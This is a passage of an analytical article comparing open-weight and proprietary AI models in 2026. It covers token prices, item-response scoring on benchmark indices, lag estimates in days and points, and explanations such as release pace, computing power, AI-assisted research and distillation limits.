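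That conclusion goes too far, because the article compares an expensive Chinese model with two of the cheapest strong American ones. Opus 5.5 at max costs about twice as much as GLM-5.4. The article also compares countries and doesn't say whether Z.ai has released GLM-5.4's weights, as it did for GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek's tokens are still very cheap. Artificial Analysis's German page lists a blended price per million tokens of $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $1.54 for Kimi, based on 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. DeepSeek's model could use eight times as many tokens as Kimi and still cost less. But it scored only 32 at launch, so it is good value mainly for easier work.

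In April, 13 models had no rival that was both cheaper and more capable, and 9 of them were open-weight. GLM-5.4 clearly isn't in that group now, and Kimi almost certainly isn't either, because GPT-6.2 Sol scores 11 points higher than Kimi for about a dollar per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may still be in the group.

Moonshot's models were already expensive to run in July, when Kimi K3 cost more on AA-Briefcase than Claude Opus 4.8, a proprietary model that it beat on the test. Moonshot then charged a third less per token for K3.1 Pro than for K3.

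These figures are for models that customers pay for by the token. A company that runs Kimi on its own machines pays for chips, electricity and staff whether or not the machines are busy. Its cost per task depends mostly on how heavily it uses them, and with steady, heavy use it could pay less per task than Moonshot's customers do.

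## How far behind open-weight models are in time

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best proprietary model of three months earlier. We can also measure the gap in index points, but their meaning changes whenever Artificial Analysis changes its tests, which it did five times in 2026. For v4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed how the tests were weighted.

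The firm also doesn't rerun every old model on each new version. Globaia used the Intelligence Index for a chart that starts in 2023, but switched to another measure in November because v5 covered only the newest models.

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside v5 to compare models released years apart on a single scale. The index estimates a model's general ability from the firm's own tests. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use each model's highest-scoring effort setting.

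### How one scale can cover different tests

Artificial Analysis estimates ability with item response theory. This method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at the same time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use a basic form called the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

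P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

P is the chance of success, a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and another has an ability of 1. The table gives their expected scores on three tests.

| Test | Difficulty | Model with ability 2 | Model with ability 1 | Gap |
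|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Hard | 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Extremely hard | 5 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The two models' abilities are one unit apart in every row, but their scores differ by anywhere from 3 to 24 points. The gap is widest when the test's difficulty lies between the two abilities, and it shrinks again on a test that almost no model can do.

The formula can also estimate a hard-test score for a model that never took that test. If an older model scored 73% on the easy test before its developer withdrew it, its ability must be 0, because a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above a test's difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is 1.5 units above that model's ability, so it would score about 18%. The two difficulties come from models that took both tests. For example, if a model scored 88% on the easy test and 38%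 on the hard one, the hard test is 2.5 units harder.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works in a similar way. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an early version that combined results from around 40 tests and about 200 models. This version added a slope for each test, because scores rise faster with ability on some tests than on others.

Estimating Rasch abilities is useful for linking tests that different models took. It adds little when every model has taken the same test. Truong and colleagues found that, on one test, Rasch abilities ranked models exactly as their average scores did.

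The method gives each model a single number for ability, which Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified. If each test in v5 had one level of difficulty, the formula would put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 1.3 units on HLE-Diamond, 0.9 on FrontierCode and 0.6 on CritPt, but behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The single number averages these differences, so the choice of tests still affects the result.

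Estimates also become less reliable when the tests are too easy. A drop from 98% to 97% lowers a model's estimated ability by 0.4 units, ten times as much as a drop from 50% to 49%. The blogger datamager, who built a similar scale from the firm's data in August, wanted at least three tests whose difficulty exceeded the best models' ability and found only two. The new tests in v5 should help, because the top scores on its percentage-based tests run from 33% to 78%, a good range for telling strong models apart.

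Distances on such a scale are less reliable than the order of the models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of ability. Leaving out tests with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, which is a lot for an index that was falling by 0.73. A lag in days depends mostly on the order of models and their release dates, so it should be more reliable than a gap in points.

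### Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to measure lag. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the number of days from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
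|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These lags range from roughly two to six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the gap on the Intelligence Index was 3 points. The gap for K3.1 Pro was 12 points on v5, but its lag in time was 31 days shorter than K3's. The shorter lag is strong evidence that the change from 3 points to 12 does not reflect a collapse by Moonshot.

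By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 and Kimi was the top open-weight model with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. That lag had grown by 29 days since Kimi's weights came out, because it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level in June, 177 days before Raschka's comparison. That puts American open-weight models about three months behind Chinese ones.

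The 64-day lag is approximate. Kimi and Fable 5.1 scored about the same. If Kimi had scored slightly higher, Raschka would have had to count from a later proprietary model, and a slightly lower score could have meant counting from an earlier one. Counting to 23 October, when Kimi first became available through Moonshot's service, gives a lag of 52 days.

Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give two examples of delays between training and release in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February, which would mean it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Moonshot releases its models sooner after training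 than Anthropic does, its technical lag is longer than the release dates suggest.

### Why estimates run from two months to ten

Other people have measured the lag with different tests. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a single version of the Intelligence Index, v4.1, to models from every year. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 results from 17 tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings for particular skills as well as for overall ability.

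| Estimate | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Average since January on the ECI | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 on v4.1 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Chinese open-weight models against the US frontier | 4 months |
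| Epoch AI | September | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | November | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, at release | 2 months |
| Raschka | December | The same model on 3 December | 3 months |

Much of the difference between Raschka's estimate of two months and Epoch AI's estimate of four may come from timing. Raschka's main figures measure open-weight models when they are closest to proprietary models. Epoch AI averages over a period that includes the weeks when the best open-weight model is no longer new.

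Moonshot's models show how much the lag depends on when and how it is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have grown to 194 days by 3 November, then dropped to 64 the next day with the release of K3.1 Pro. The average over that period is about 145 days. A reported lag of two, three, five or six months could therefore be accurate for the same two releases.

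Epoch AI's overall estimate has been fairly steady. An earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points on the ECI, and May's was four months, or 8 points. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 8 points is two-fifths of the gap between them. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in, which can shift old scores by a few points. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) changed the index's statistical method to get better-justified error ranges.

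The lag also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber tests, although it scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on v5. On the furniture test, which used 60 photos from three assembly jobs, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight developers can be close behind on coding, where they put a lot of effort, and further behind on skills that fewer customers ask for.

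Open-weight models lag by eight to ten months on private tests, about twice their lag on public ones. This is the best evidence in these estimates that public tests overstate open-weight models' abilities. But private tests may also be harder or cover skills that developers neglect, and 110 results across 17 tests is only six or seven per test. In v5, Kimi is further behind on two public tests than on the private ones, so whether a test is private can't fully explain the size of the lag.

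Cloutier and colleagues reject the idea of one continuous trend and divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own four tests. They argue that every test belongs to an era, because people design it to distinguish between the models of the day and lose interest once developers have mastered it. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the proprietary model that began it.

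- In the era of early scaling, the tests covered school arithmetic, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2, the first open-weight model to come near, scored 39.9. An open-weight model closed that gap in July 2024.
- The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months.
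- In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2.

They conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era. But three eras are very few for a trend, and going from 8.5 months to 6 is much less than halving. The result also depends on the choice of when each era begins.

Even if the trend is right, it measures how quickly open-weight developers catch up with the first model of an era, which is different from Raschka's lag. That time can keep shrinking while the newest proprietary models stay several months ahead. By June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 index points ahead.

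Cloutier and colleagues also see limits in their own scores. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their set of tests, but SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to tests, especially public ones, being an imperfect stand-in for real work.

Extending a trend line is riskier still. Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that a frontier open-source model would appear on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

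### The gap in points before v5

The Intelligence Index allows a fair comparison between models scored on the same version. The table shows the gap at several points in time and the index version used to measure each one.

| Date | Version | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | v4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| Late January | v4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | Kimi K2.5, about 47 | 4 |
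| 30 April | v4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late September | v4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3 or better, at least 44 | At most 14 |
| 23 October | v4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

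(Both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro count as open-weight from launch here, although their weights came out 11 and 12 days later.)

The two January figures are probably compatible. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the DeepLearning.AI article on the launch of v4.0, gives a gap of 9 points. 虎嗅网 gives a gap of 4 points for January, when Kimi K2.5 ranked fifth in the world and GLM-4.7 eighth. Moonshot released K2.5 late in the month, so the gap seems to have shrunk from 9 points to 4 within a few weeks. Any later widening looks larger when measured from 4 points than from 9.

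The gap in this table falls sharply when a strong open-weight model is released, then grows again as proprietary developers respond. Kimi K3 cut it from 9 points to 3 in July, with no change in the index version. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted at the time that the top three models came from three different companies and were only 3 points apart. So the 9-point increase in October is unusual mainly because it came from the new tests rather than a new model.

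Signs of the v5 result appeared much earlier, in April, when the overall gap was 6 points. Artificial Analysis reported then that the gap was still wide on the hardest tests. The three best open-weight models scored between 4% and 12% on the physics test CritPt, against 27% for GPT-5.5, and 43–46% on an older terminal test, against 61%. On AA-Omniscience, the best of the three scored 6 and Google's best model scored 33. An index with more weight on these tests would have shown a much wider gap in April too.

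Over the longer period of a year, however, the gap halved on a single version of the index, which used the same tests throughout. The same report gave the best open-weight model of spring 2025 a score of 22, about 13 points below the leading proprietary model.

### From 12 points to 18 after the launch

The gap kept growing after October. By 8 December, according to 虎嗅网, Claude Fable 5.2 led v5 with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47. American models' lead over Chinese ones had grown from 12 points to 18 in six weeks.

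虎嗅网 doesn't report whether MiniMax has released M4's weights. The company has released weights before, including M2.7's, but may not have done so for M4. The gap between proprietary and open-weight models is 18 points either way, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, also scored 47.

The gap grew from 12 points to 18 almost entirely because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released better models, which raised the leading score by 7 points. The index still had the same nine tests, so new tests can't explain the increase. Small corrections can explain a little of it. Kimi gained a point without any new release, so the best Chinese score had barely moved since October. The earlier increase from 3 points to 12 came from a change in measurement.

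The Progress Index also suggests that proprietary models improved faster in the autumn. They went from about 323 on 9 June to about 337 on 1 September and 368 by 3 December, a gain of about 14 points in the first 84 days and 31 in the next 93. This estimate assumes that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored close to the open-weight models that later matched them. At the faster pace, a developer three months behind proprietary models trails by about twice as many points as before, even if it improves as quickly as they do.

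虎嗅网 gives several reasons why American companies are pulling away, and they aren't equally convincing.

**Faster releases** are the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 62, on 17 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, and Fable 5.2 had taken the lead by early December. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3.

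Some of the gap's widening may thus be due to when it was measured. In early December, the American companies had just released new models, while Kimi had been out for six weeks. Chinese companies were improving too. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 2 December, scored 10 points more than GLM-5.3. But frequent releases only get improvements to customers sooner, so something else must explain why the models improved so much.

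**Computing power** is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of the year. That is five times as much as ByteDance's Seed team has and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. Companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the difference in how much they use for training could be larger or smaller.

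A 36-fold advantage in computing power also makes less difference than it seems to. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of computing power, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. DeepSeek is only about five doublings behind. Computing power explains a lasting American lead well, but it doesn't explain as well why the lead grew by half in six weeks, since the advantage in chips existed before November.

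**AI-assisted research** could explain an acceleration, because it has grown very quickly. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of model development tasks under human supervision in February and 26% in August. OpenAI's researchers used 0.5 working days of AI agents' time per person per day in May and 5.7 in October. These figures measure how much work the agents do rather than its effect on research, which is harder to see. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI rose to 1.68 times their 2025 level, a far smaller increase than the elevenfold rise in agents' time.

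The comparison is also incomplete because 虎嗅网 gives no figures for Moonshot, MiniMax or DeepSeek. If their researchers use agents just as heavily, the agents may speed everyone up without widening the gap. The American labs would gain an advantage if their unreleased models were much better research assistants, or if they had many more chips to run the experiments that agents propose. In that case, AI-assisted research and computing power would reinforce each other, as 虎嗅网 expects.

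**Limits on distillation** are the hardest reason to assess. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Cloutier and colleagues list it among the reasons no company's advances stay secret for long. 虎嗅网 says that American companies are now making distillation harder by blocking attempts and encrypting outputs, while export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips.

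If these barriers were already working, new open-weight models should lag further behind proprietary ones than earlier models did. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days, down from 95 days for Kimi K3. MiniMax-M4, released on 3 December, was about 93 days behind if its tie with Kimi on v5 carries over to the Progress Index. That is longer than K3.1 Pro's lag but almost the same as Kimi K3's in July, when the gap on the index was 3 points.
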